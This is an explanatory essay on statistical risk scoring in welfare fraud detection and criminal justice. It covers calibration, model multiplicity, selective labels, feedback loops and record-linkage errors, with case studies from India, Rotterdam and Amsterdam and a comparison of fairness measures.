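Calibration does not show that everyone with a 15% score has a 15% chance, as the first example assumed. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two imaginary worlds. In one, the probability of rain is one half every day. In the other, God picked half the days at random before time began, and it is certain to rain on those days and no others. Nobody could tell these worlds apart from rainfall records. Likewise, a group with a calibrated score of 15% might contain people who each have a 15% chance, or 15% who are certain to have the outcome and 85% who are certain not to.

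Looking at smaller groups helps only up to a point. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a score of 15%, and 150 of them have the outcome. Of the 400 who moved house in the past year, 108 (27%) have the outcome, compared with 42 (7%) of the 600 who did not move. Of the 500 who are parents, 60 (12%) have it. A mother who moved in the past year therefore belongs to three groups, with rates of 15%, 27% and 12%. All three rates are correct, but none is obviously the right one for her.

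The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the reference-class problem. An official could try to solve it by looking only at parents who have moved, then only at those who share the mother's age, trade and town. Roth and colleagues point out that each added detail leaves fewer people to calculate a rate from. In the end the group contains only her, and no rate can be calculated until she has or has not had the outcome.

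The problem weakens the common argument that a score calibrated separately for, say, men and women means the same thing for a man as for a woman. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this is true only on average within the groups someone chose to check. A woman may also be a tenant, a migrant or a nurse, and the score may be badly calibrated for any of those groups. Checking more groups doesn't solve this, because the people an imperfect model got wrong form a group for which its scores are not calibrated, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group.

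*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), by contrast, argues that the reference-class problem is not really a problem, because different methods are calibrated on different sets of people and users can choose a method calibrated on the sets they care about. This works for a planner, who knows which districts she has to plan for. It is less useful to the mother, because the agency chooses the sets and she may have good reason to prefer a different one.

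### Equally accurate models that disagree

Agencies rarely choose a reference class explicitly; their choice of model determines it. Several models can be about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

Pate and colleagues measured how much a patient's QRISK score depends on which risk factors the model includes. They started with a model that used the same risk factors as the version in use, then added others, such as other diagnoses, the calendar year and the patient's region. Doctors in England offer a statin to patients whose risk is 10% or more. For women whom the starting model put just below that threshold, at 9% to 10%, the fullest model gave risks that mostly ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%. Some of this spread is not arbitrary, because a model that allows for falling rates of disease is probably better.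 But the usual measure of how well the models ranked patients changed only between 0.86 and 0.87, so a doctor could hardly have used it to choose between them.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied predictions of whether a prisoner will return to prison after release. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate this since 2009, and its scores inform parole decisions. The researchers trained simple points-based models on past releases and kept 78 whose training accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best they found. They then applied all 78 to the 1,881 people released in 2019.

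Every model made the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. For the remaining 30%, or roughly 560 people, the prediction depended on which model the prison used. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold, although they gave very different weights to facts such as a prisoner's record and education.

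Other researchers have found more disagreement. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on repeated random samples of COMPAS, a much-studied set of records on American defendants. For each person they calculated the probability that two of the models would give the same answer:

1 − 2ab ÷ (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of models, a is the number that predict reoffending and b is the number that do not. The result is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split 51 to 50. For nearly a quarter of the defendants it was about 0.5, which is no more consistent than a coin toss. Singh and Castillo suggest that their models agreed more because the models had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's risk for progress in rehabilitation. Whatever the reason, an agency has to measure the disagreement among its own models and cannot rely on a figure from another study.

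Models that agree about a person can all be wrong. The best PreFer models, for example, all missed some of the same new parents. Multiplicity, as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) puts it, concerns whether a prediction "could have been different under an equally valid model". When such models disagree about a person, an agency has little to say to that person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a lender whose model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved.

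Roth and colleagues argue that when two models disagree about individuals, the disagreement can usually be reduced. Suppose that two models score 100,000 people, and that for 10,000 of them model A gives about 30% and model B about 10%. That group is large enough to check against the records, which show that 12% of them had the outcome. Model A is clearly wrong about this group, so its owner lowers those scores by 18 points, which reduces the average squared error there by 0.18², or about 0.03. The owners then look for another large group on which the models differ, and repeat the process. Each correction makes one of the models more accurate, so the process has to stop, and by then the models agree about almost everyone.

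The method requires both parties to accept the same data. It guarantees that their models will agree about most people, but the predictions may still be wrong. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% about whom two models still disagree. Agreement about the other 99% does not help Kasey. They suggest that, because such cases are few, an agency could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is best for the person.

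Singh and Castillo tested the more generous option on the Catalan data by giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models produced. Under this rule, a prisoner counts as likely to return only if every model predicts it. The rule wrongly classed 28% of non-returning prisoners as a risk, compared with 43% for single models of the same general type, but it missed 31% of returning prisoners, up from 17%. Average accuracy across the two groups was about the same, so the rule mostly shifted the burden of errors from prisoners to the public. They defend this for punitive decisions, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused.

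### Judging people on their own conduct

Even if an agency had a calibrated score that barely changed from one good model to another, a claimant could still object that the agency was judging her by what other people did. The legal scholar Barbara Underwood raised a version of this objection in 1979, worrying that predicting people's behaviour from statistics treats them as predictable objects rather than as people who can choose. David Wasserman, also a legal writer, argued in 1991 that such reasoning ignores a person's capacity "to diverge from his associates or from his past".

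Courts are similarly uneasy about purely statistical evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out a well-known puzzle in 1977. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid, and there are no tickets to show who did. A civil court needs only to find a claim more probable than not. The chance that any given spectator did not pay is 50.1%, so the organiser ought to win a case against any of them, and by the same reasoning against all thousand, including the 499 who paid. Most people who have written about the puzzle think he should lose.

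One explanation is that evidence differs in how much it depends on what the person did. If a witness says she saw a man climb the fence to get in without paying, she would probably not have said so had he paid. The count of spectators would have been practically the same whether he paid or not. A factual check of register data is like the witness's report, because a mismatch would probably not exist if the claimant had declared the right amount. But a score based on a claimant's age, address and family would be the same however honestly she had filled in the form. Scores that include her own past conduct, such as missed appointments, fall somewhere in between.

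Philosophers disagree about what it means to treat someone as an individual. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen quote Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's view that the treatment must draw on "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical, reasonably available". An official may therefore use a risk score, but must also consider the claimant's file if it is reasonably available. This account fits a common complaint about automated decisions. But it also allows an official to rely on the score alone when no other information is reasonably available, which is when the claimant has most reason to complain.

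Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, thinks the requirement is about respect. He asks officials to recognise a person's autonomy, which includes giving weight to the choices she has made and leaving open what she will choose next. They may still generalise from experience. He objects that Lippert-Rasmussen's version amounts to a general duty to gather enough evidence, one that is not specific to people. Munch and Knudsen answer that a state can violate someone's autonomy, for instance by wrongly locking her up, while still seeing her as an individual. They propose that officials should attend to people's agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions behind what they do. Judging someone by her social group alone, without evidence of any of these, would not meet this requirement.

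### The reply that all evidence generalises

*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) notes Frederick Schauer's argument that every assessment of an individual involves some generalisation. A bank statement counts against a claimant because bank statements are usually accurate. A court believes a witness who stood close by in good light because such witnesses are usually right. On this view, "individual" evidence differs from a risk score only in how reliable the generalisation is, and an accurate score might be fairer than a careless interview.

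*Differences that make a difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking, and gives the example of an employer who expects young women to leave work to raise children. An ambitious applicant who has never considered leaving will ask him not to judge her by her group. Her objection applies whether he relies on a hunch or a model, so taking the model away would not resolve it.

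Schauer's argument does seem to defeat the claim that statistics are a wholly separate kind of evidence, but it does not show that all generalisations are alike. A bank statement relies on a generalisation about how reliably banks record transactions, but it is still about the claimant's own account. A risk score relies on how often people who resemble her have broken a rule. She can dispute the statement by showing that a payment was not hers. She can also correct a mistake in the data behind her score, but if the data are right, she can only dispute whether she is like the others, and her own honesty is not recorded anywhere. *People are not coins* (2022) defends a modest version of the distinction, claiming only that the difference matters at first sight, and in some cases rather than all.

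*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) describes another approach, which is to set aside the question of individual treatment and ask who is wrongly judged, how many of them there are, and what a more accurate method would cost. This makes the dispute easier to work through, since a precision of 7% would be hard to defend for a fine and perhaps easier for a polite request for a document. But it cannot explain why the rodeo organiser should lose, unless a 49.9% chance of error is too high. In that case, he should win if only ten of the thousand spectators have paid, and many people would still hesitate to make those ten pay twice. The approach also requires an agency to know how many people it has wrongly flagged, and that number comes from its own inspectors' decisions about who broke the rules.

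## What a fraud model learns from past investigations and faulty records

A benefit agency's only record of fraud is its history of whom inspectors investigated and what they concluded. A model trained on that history learns to predict the inspectors' conclusions.

Amnesty International contrasts benefit fraud with credit card fraud, where detection is more reliable. A card payment is a single event, and the bank can quickly ask the cardholder whether she made it. A benefit claim runs for months or years, and to show fraud an agency has to show intent, which may take a court case. Agencies often label claims by whether they were wrong instead, because that is easier to establish. The Dutch tax authority, for example, rated applications for "potential fraud" by how closely they resembled earlier inaccurate ones.

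### Honest mistakes in the training data

Suppose that of the city's 500 incorrect housing benefit claims, 400 are honest mistakes and 100 are fraudulent. The city flags 1,000 people, finds 300 incorrect claims and reports a precision of 30%. But people who make honest mistakes may share traits that show up in their records, such as irregular hours or a household that keeps changing, while someone hiding a second job has reason to look ordinary. The model might therefore find 260 of the 400 honest mistakes but only 40 of the 100 fraudulent claims, so its precision for fraud would be 4%. The city could not discover this, because its inspectors recorded both kinds of claim as "incorrect".

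This does little harm if the city only wants to correct payments, because it is then looking for mistaken payments. It becomes harmful when officials call the score a fraud risk and treat the people with the highest scores as suspects. Flagging the Luton claimant who had to repay £27,474 would count as a success for such a model, although the council attributed the case to claimant error.

Inspectors' procedures affect the label too. If an inspector marks a claim "incorrect" whenever a document fails to arrive in time, the model will partly learn to predict who has trouble with paperwork.

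### Claims that nobody checked

The city's inspectors examined 2,000 claims over several years, and nobody knows whether the rest were correct. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are known only for people someone selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and explains it through bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one learns whether he would have returned to court, so the records lack the outcome that a bail model is meant to predict. Welfare agencies have the opposite gap, because they know most about the people they already suspected. Rotterdam, for example, sent its highest-scoring claimants to investigators each year.

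Outcomes for people who were not investigated are hardest to estimate when the official who chose the cases knew something that the records do not contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem. Suppose 200 single parents have identical records. Neighbours have phoned the city about 20 of them, and inspectors visit those 20 and find ten incorrect claims. The phone calls are not in the training data, so the model gives all 200 parents a 50% chance of an incorrect claim. The true rate for the whole group could be as low as 5%, if all 180 unchecked claims are correct, or as high as 95%, if none of them are.

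An analyst needs assumptions to replace that range with a single figure. One is that, among people with identical records, those whom inspectors checked were no more likely to have an incorrect claim than those they did not check. The neighbours' calls make that false here. Another is that every kind of person had some chance of being checked and some chance of not being checked, which is false if inspectors never visit pensioners.

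Missing outcomes also make it hard for a city to check whether its model treats groups equally. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparity only among people whose outcomes the decision-maker has seen. The city could use a second model to guess the missing outcomes, but that model's mistakes would distort the result. It can still compare the share of each group that it flags, because this doesn't require knowing the outcomes.

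### How extra checks produce extra findings

Missing labels can also make an old imbalance grow. Suppose the city has two districts, East and West, each with 5,000 claimants, and 5% of claims are incorrect in both, every year. The city can inspect 1,000 claimants a year. Out of habit it starts with 600 in East and 400 in West, chosen at random within each district. Each year it moves 100 inspections to the district where it found more errors.

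| Year | Inspections in East | Inspections in West | Errors found in East | Errors found in West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

By the fifth year, every recorded error comes from East, and 250 incorrect claims in West go unnoticed. The number of people in East inspected despite making a correct claim has risen from 570 to 950. The city cannot detect this from its overall results, because it finds 50 errors every year however it divides the inspections.

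The loop depends on how the city interprets its findings. If it had allocated inspections in proportion to the errors found, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40. If it had divided the errors by the number of inspections, it would have seen a 5% error rate in both districts from the first year. Amnesty International argues that when the authorities look harder and find more, nobody can tell whether the underlying rate is really higher. This argument is strong for arrests, because police rarely count the times an officer looked and saw nothing, but weaker for a benefit agency, which knows how many people it inspected.

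Most of the research on such loops concerns the police. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled a system that sends officers to an area, records the crimes they find and uses those records to decide where to send them next. They proved that it can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. Correcting the data that goes into the system does remove it, and the system can then learn the true rate. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes Kristian Lum and William Isaac's finding that PredPol, a popular American policing program, marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. Police who then patrol those areas more heavily will make more arrests there, which seems to confirm the forecast.

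The same process is harder to notice inside a model, where it can occur if developers count every unchecked claimant as correct or include the number of past investigations as a variable. Training only on the checked cases is also unsafe. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model with a single adjustable weight decides whom to accept, and everyone it accepts turns out well. Because the new data contain no failures, retraining pushes the weight to the highest value allowed. An agency that retrains only on the people it flagged likewise gets no evidence about anyone else.

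### Records that are wrong

All of this assumes the records are accurate. An address can go out of date without anyone lying, for example when an adult son leaves home and does not report the move. His mother's claim to live alone then conflicts with the register, and an inspector who trusts the register may label her claim incorrect. People who move often probably have more outdated records.

Linking records adds its own errors, especially where agencies share no identity number. Telangana, a state in southern India, uses a system called Samagra Vedika to combine data from as many as 30 government databases on more than 30 million residents. A technical explainer by Amnesty International (2024) describes the system's method, known as entity resolution. The databases all hold names, addresses and dates of birth, but clerks enter them differently, so "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one may be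 "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another. The software first discards pairs of records that cannot match, then scores how likely each remaining pair is to concern the same person, and finally groups the matching pairs into profiles.

Lowering the score required to match two records finds more true matches but also merges more records that belong to different people. Suppose that a million families hold ration cards and 2% of them own a car, which disqualifies them. Software that identifies 90% of the owners, and wrongly attaches a car to only 1% of the other families, will flag 18,000 owners and 9,800 families without a car. If all of these families lost their cards, more than a third of the cancelled cards would belong to families that had broken no rule.

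Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that an algorithmic system called Samagra Vedika confused the husband of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, with a car owner. Her husband was a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, and the car owner was named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the system only by giving reasons and evidence, and in 2021 they refused to renew the card that had entitled her to rice at one rupee a kilogram instead of about forty. With help from a local charity, she traced the car's real owner. The officials admitted the mistake but refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which the reporters say was untrue.

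The software had only estimated that the car record was about Bee's husband, but officials treated the estimate as a fact. If Telangana trained a fraud model on its rejected applications, her household's application would be recorded as a false claim and would tend to raise the fraud scores of families in similar conditions.

It is uncertain how often this happened. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019, but it brought Samagra Vedika into the scheme only in 2016, so the system cannot have caused all of these cancellations. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. The News Minute put their number at over 1.9 million and Deccan Herald at 2.1 million. By July the state had received 491,899 applications and processed 205,734, of which it had approved 15,471 (7.5%).

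The figure does not quite support the reporters' conclusion that the state had wrongly cancelled at least 7.5% of the cards, because most cardholders never applied, and those who did were probably more likely to be eligible. But some eligible people will have died or given up, and officials could have wrongly rejected an applicant a second time, as they did with Bee. The state has said that it attached a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5% of cases and corrected most of these errors. Even a 2% error rate across 1.9 million cards would affect 38,000 families.

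Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official, told South First that the algorithm filtered out spurious applications with an efficiency of up to 95% (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*). This sounds like recall, the share of spurious applications that a system catches, and a system can have high recall while rejecting many honest families. Amnesty International tried to audit the software but could not get access, and the state refused to release the source code because the company that built it held the rights.

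### Living people recorded as dead

Haryana, in northern India, uses the national Aadhaar number in its family identity scheme, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, to link each family to records of births, deaths, property, tax and electricity use. A shared number ensures that a record reaches the right file, but not that the record is correct. Magzter's *One ID Many Benefits* describes a man in Sonepat whom the scheme listed as dead because an official had issued his father's death certificate in his name.

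Dhuli Chand, aged 102, lost his pension in the same way. His family visited the district offices at least ten times. He then rode to meet officials in a mock wedding procession, with a placard saying he was alive, and they restored the money. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) also follows a couple whose status changed back to "alive" in the family database while another database still listed them as dead. Their pensions resumed about six months after they stopped.

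Haryana says it stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows over three years because they had died, and most of them presumably had. But in August 2023 the chief minister told the state assembly that re-verification had found 44,050 of 63,353 people whose old-age pensions the state had halted on the basis of family data to be eligible after all. That is a precision of about 30%, as in the city example, but Haryana stopped the payments before checking.

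By 18 February 2023 the state had stopped 104,655 pensions of all types and restored 67,614, or 65%, according to a written answer in the Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023). About half of the restorations were in one district, Yamunanagar, which suggests one large error there, though no explanation is given. Outside Yamunanagar, the state had restored 50% of the pensions it stopped, but the checks were unfinished. It had restored 61% of those stopped in 2021–22 and only 20% of those stopped in 2022–23, so the final share was probably higher than 50%.

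According to the same answer, the state relied on information that beneficiaries had supplied. It is hard to believe this was true in every case, because the database listed an income of 600,000 rupees a year for both a widow, Daya Kor, and her nine-year-old granddaughter. Where neither linked records nor a visit could establish a family's income, the state derived it with what it called "logic-based artificial intelligence", and it has not disclosed the method.

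The problem has continued. In July 2026 Haryana announced that inspectors would re-verify about 400,000 cancelled ration cards door to door, according to Punjab Kesari's *हरियाणा सरकार की बड़ी राहत* (2026). In September the state cancelled another 13,265, and Punjab Kesari reported that the reasons included recorded rises in income and high electricity bills. The same month Punjab Kesari found an 80-year-old man living at home with his wife in Faridabad, although official records listed him as having died eighteen months earlier. Rainforest Journalism Fund has published similar cases from Rajasthan.

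Delhi cancelled 179,825 ration cards in July 2026, covering 745,107 people, mostly because tax records showed a relative with a high income. The officials quoted in The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026) did not say how many cancellations were mistakes. An error rate of 1% would affect about 7,500 people.

### Training on a random sample

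The usual remedy for selective labels is to inspect some people at random, whatever their score. This is possible because an unchecked benefit claim is already correct or incorrect, whereas a loan that a bank never made has no outcome to discover.

The city could set aside 200 of its 1,000 yearly inspections for randomly chosen people. It would lose fewer than 50 findings a year, since it would drop only the lowest-scoring people on its list and would find about ten errors among the random cases. After five years it would have 1,000 random cases with about 50 errors. That is enough to estimate the base rate and roughly estimate recall, though not much for training a complicated model. Random selection would also keep some inspectors in West, so the feedback loop could not move them all elsewhere.

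Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that works with the government, uses such statistical tests to judge the criteria in a profile. It examined a profile that DUO, the student finance agency, had used to select students for checks on grants for living away from home. The profile used type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. The first two had no statistical support. Distance had predictive value, but it was so closely tied to migration background that Algorithm Audit judged it inappropriate as well.

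Amnesty International objects to treating random samples as the truth about who breaks the rules. Random selection removes only the bias in who gets inspected. Social and economic conditions still affect people's behaviour, and officials still decide what to measure and how to interpret it.

Recorded errors depend partly on how officials inspect claims. Suppose that 10% of claims are incorrect in both East and West, but inspectors catch 80% of the errors in East, where they ask more questions, and 50% in West. Random inspections would find errors in 8% of claims in East and 5% in West. Inspecting more people would make these estimates more precise but no closer to 10%. Dividing the number of errors found by the number of inspections would not help either.

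This matters more when the label depends on an inspector's judgement. An inspector needs little judgement to identify an undeclared wage that appears in an employer's report, but a great deal to decide whether two people sharing a flat live as a couple or whether an omission was deliberate. The city could measure part of the problem by giving the same files, without names or addresses, to two inspectors and counting their disagreements, but this would not reveal a prejudice that both share.

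Random sampling does even less to correct the categories used in the records. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi found that the database Peru uses to target welfare helps to define who deserves support, according to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*. If a rule suits one kind of household better than another, a random sample will still accurately record who breaks it. Such a rule would be unfair even without a model, but a model can concentrate enforcement on the households the rule suits least.

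Amnesty International goes further and says that patterns in random samples should count as spurious unless the agency has a tested theory of what causes them. Algorithm Audit replied that its standard does require a "clear and substantive relationship" between a criterion and the risk, and Amnesty International answered that the standard does not define what counts as one. The demand for a theory seems too strong for prediction, because a link that holds in repeated random samples can help to find errors even if nobody can explain it. It is more persuasive as a limit on what an official may hold against a person, since a student who asks why DUO chose her deserves a better reason than her age.

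Random samples are better at discrediting a profile than at justifying one, because the agency's own inspectors label the cases. The agency has little reason to keep a criterion that cannot predict even those labels, but one that does predict them may reflect the inspectors' habits. Amnesty International accepts random selection as a replacement for profiling. The same inspectors would carry out the random checks with the same prejudices, but their findings would no longer determine whom they visit next.

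## Who gets flagged in Rotterdam, Amsterdam, Sweden, Denmark and France

Until 2021 Rotterdam chose welfare recipients for investigation in three ways. It drew some at random, called in others for studies of a particular question, and selected the rest using a machine-learning model that ranked all recipients. The city added findings from all three to the model's training data, which therefore mixed randomly chosen cases with cases chosen for other reasons.

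Outsiders rarely get to examine such a model. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam handed over both its code and the trained model. The city also accidentally released real training records in the source code of a file of charts. The reporters could therefore feed records into the model and see how the scores changed.

### What raised a score in Rotterdam

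Rotterdam began using the model in 2017, with help from the consultancy Accenture, and scored each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients between 0 and 1. The model consisted of 500 small decision trees, each using up to nine questions about a person. The same general method won the Dutch birth challenge. The model had 315 inputs. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) gives examples, including the length of someone's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. Some inputs were caseworkers' opinions, including remarks on a person's appearance.

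The city referred the top tenth of the ranking for investigation, although inspectors typically took on only 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Some had to send bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a large repayment, or to a cut in benefits or their end.

The reporters compared groups in two ways. First, they scored the real training records and checked how often each group, such as men or women, scored above the threshold. Second, they made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, left the other entries unchanged and scored both. The second method isolates the effect of the gender entry, while the first also reflects every other difference between the men and women in the data.

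| Comparison | How much more often the model flagged the first group |
|---|---|
| Everyone given poor Dutch, against everyone given good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Everyone changed to a woman, against everyone changed to a man | 1.25 times |
| Real recipients with money problems, against those without | More than 2 times |
| Mothers with money problems, against men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
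| Migrant mothers, against single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

Parents' share of the flagged group was 1.7 times their share of the training data. When the reporters changed only the data on parenthood, that factor fell to 1.09 for people with one child. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from other entries that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

Age had the largest effect of any input. Changing age alone could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, and younger people scored higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880, so the high scores for young adults were based on very few cases.

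Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. "Fraud" here included honest mistakes, and random checks found some breach of the rules among about 21% of recipients. If the 50% means that people flagged by the model were one and a half times as likely to have broken a rule, an inspector with 1,000 cases would find about 315 breaches with the model and 210 without it. The other 685 people flagged by the model would be investigated without having broken any rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's error curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given the city's figure, but the model used 315 facts about each of 30,000 people, which is a lot of personal data for 105 extra findings.

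### Language as a stand-in for origin

About 20 of the inputs to Rotterdam's model concerned language. Language can be a proxy for ethnic origin, meaning that it can carry information about origin even when a model has no entry for it.

Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit, half of them migrants. Of the 500 migrants, 200 have not passed a language test, compared with 10 of the 500 people born in the country. A model flags 20% of those who have not passed and 10% of those who have. It flags 70 migrants (40 + 30) and 51 people born in the country (2 + 49), or 14% against about 10%, although migrant status is not one of its inputs. A migrant who has passed the test has the same 10% chance of being flagged as anyone else who has passed.

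Language is only loosely linked to origin. In Rotterdam, people who spoke a language besides Dutch were over-represented among those flagged by a factor of 1.4, but Turkish speakers were under-represented. The city pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have trouble reading and writing, but it still concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migration background.

Deleting those inputs might not have solved the problem, because the model also used caseworkers' estimates of how long each recipient would need to find a job. Caseworkers often expected a long wait for people who had not passed the language requirement, so the estimates would still have contained some of the same information.

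van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found the bias before it used the model, by reading the list of inputs against the history of Dutch policy towards single mothers and migrants. The list is certainly enough to raise the question. But it does not show the size or direction of an effect, and a reader would hardly have guessed from it that Turkish speakers got lower scores or that parenthood alone made little difference.

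Rotterdam put the system on hold in mid-2021, though some accounts, including theirs, wrongly say that the city dropped it after the reporters published in 2023. The city says it had changed the selection of inputs four times and could not eliminate the bias that its internal tests kept finding.

### Five ways to compare two groups

Lighthouse Reports could show that Rotterdam's model flagged some groups more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often, because the city withheld the results of the investigations. If one group makes more errors in its benefit claims, a model that works will flag more of its members. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures for deciding when such a difference is unfair.

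Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 claimants, with 300 incorrect claims in A and 100 in B. A model flags 300 people in A and 100 in B, and finds 60% of the incorrect claims in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged, claim incorrect | 180 | 60 |
| Flagged, claim correct (false positives) | 120 | 40 |
| **Selection rate** (flagged ÷ everyone in the group) | 30% | 10% |
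| **Precision** | 60% | 60% |
| **Recall** | 60% | 60% |
| **False positive rate** (false positives ÷ people with correct claims) | 17% | 4% |
| **False positive share** (false positives ÷ everyone in the group) | 12% | 4% |

Researchers use "statistical parity" or "demographic parity" to mean equal selection rates, and "predictive parity" to mean equal precision. An official can call this model fair because 60% of its flags are right in both groups. But among people with correct claims, those in group A are nearly four times as likely to be inspected as those in group B, and they can call the model unfair for that reason.

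Adjusting the model cannot satisfy both of them. The number of false positives equals the number of incorrect claims found, multiplied by (1 − precision) ÷ precision. The number of incorrect claims found is the recall multiplied by the number of people with incorrect claims. Dividing the false positives by the number of people with correct claims gives:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

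If two groups have the same recall and precision but different base rates, their false positive rates also differ. The last fraction, the base rate divided by one minus the base rate, is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, for group A and 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, for group B.

An agency could give both groups the same precision and false positive rate if it let recall differ. With a precision of 60% and a false positive rate of 4%, the model would wrongly flag 28 people in A and find 42 of the 300 incorrect claims, a recall of 14%. In B it would wrongly flag 36 people and find 54 of 100, a recall of 54%. At a false positive rate of 10%, a precision of 60% would be impossible in B, because the model would have to find 135 incorrect claims in a group that has only 100. For recall to be equal as well, the model would have to wrongly flag no one.

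This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, an American system for predicting reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that developed COMPAS rejected both the finding and ProPublica's measure. Nearly every such dispute since has involved the choice of measure.

Rotterdam's programmers had written a script that compared selection rates to check whether people of one gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth. The city confirmed that nobody used it. Lighthouse Reports also relied on selection rates, because it had no outcomes to calculate the other measures from.

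### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam gave the same reporters its model, its code and a good deal of outcome data. It began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to avoid what had gone wrong elsewhere. Caseworkers review each new welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped a model could take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often.

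Smart Check used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postcodes. It excluded age partly because the Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to it. The committee still opposed the project, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm that lets people see how it arrives at a score.

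In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although nationality was not an input, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much a finding of bias depends on the measure used.

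| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (1 − precision) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three rows, and Dutch applicants do worse on the last. Judging by these figures, caseworkers had marked about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases as worth investigating. These base rates reflect the caseworkers' judgement, including any prejudice, and are far higher than the roughly 7% they flagged among ordinary applicants.

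Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of each whole group that is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so no group should bear more of them. It rejected the share of flags that are wrong because it thought this mainly measured the model's efficiency. The argument is reasonable, but the false positive share can hide part of the burden on a group with a high rate of incorrect applications. A smaller proportion of such a group has correct applications, so even a high risk for each of those people can add up to a modest share of the whole group. The non-Dutch false positive share was 1.3 times the Dutch one, while the false positive rate, which counts only people with correct applications, was 1.7 times as high.

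### How the reweighting worked

To correct the gap, the city gave some past cases more weight than others in training. Suppose officials marked 20 of 50 Western nationals and 30 of 50 non-Western nationals as worth investigating. A simple version of the method multiplies each marked Western case by 1.25 and each marked non-Western case by 0.83, so both sets of marked cases count as 25. It swaps the two weights for the unmarked cases. Half of each group is then marked as worth investigating in the weighted data, and the model can no longer learn to treat something as a sign of error just because it is associated with a non-Western nationality.

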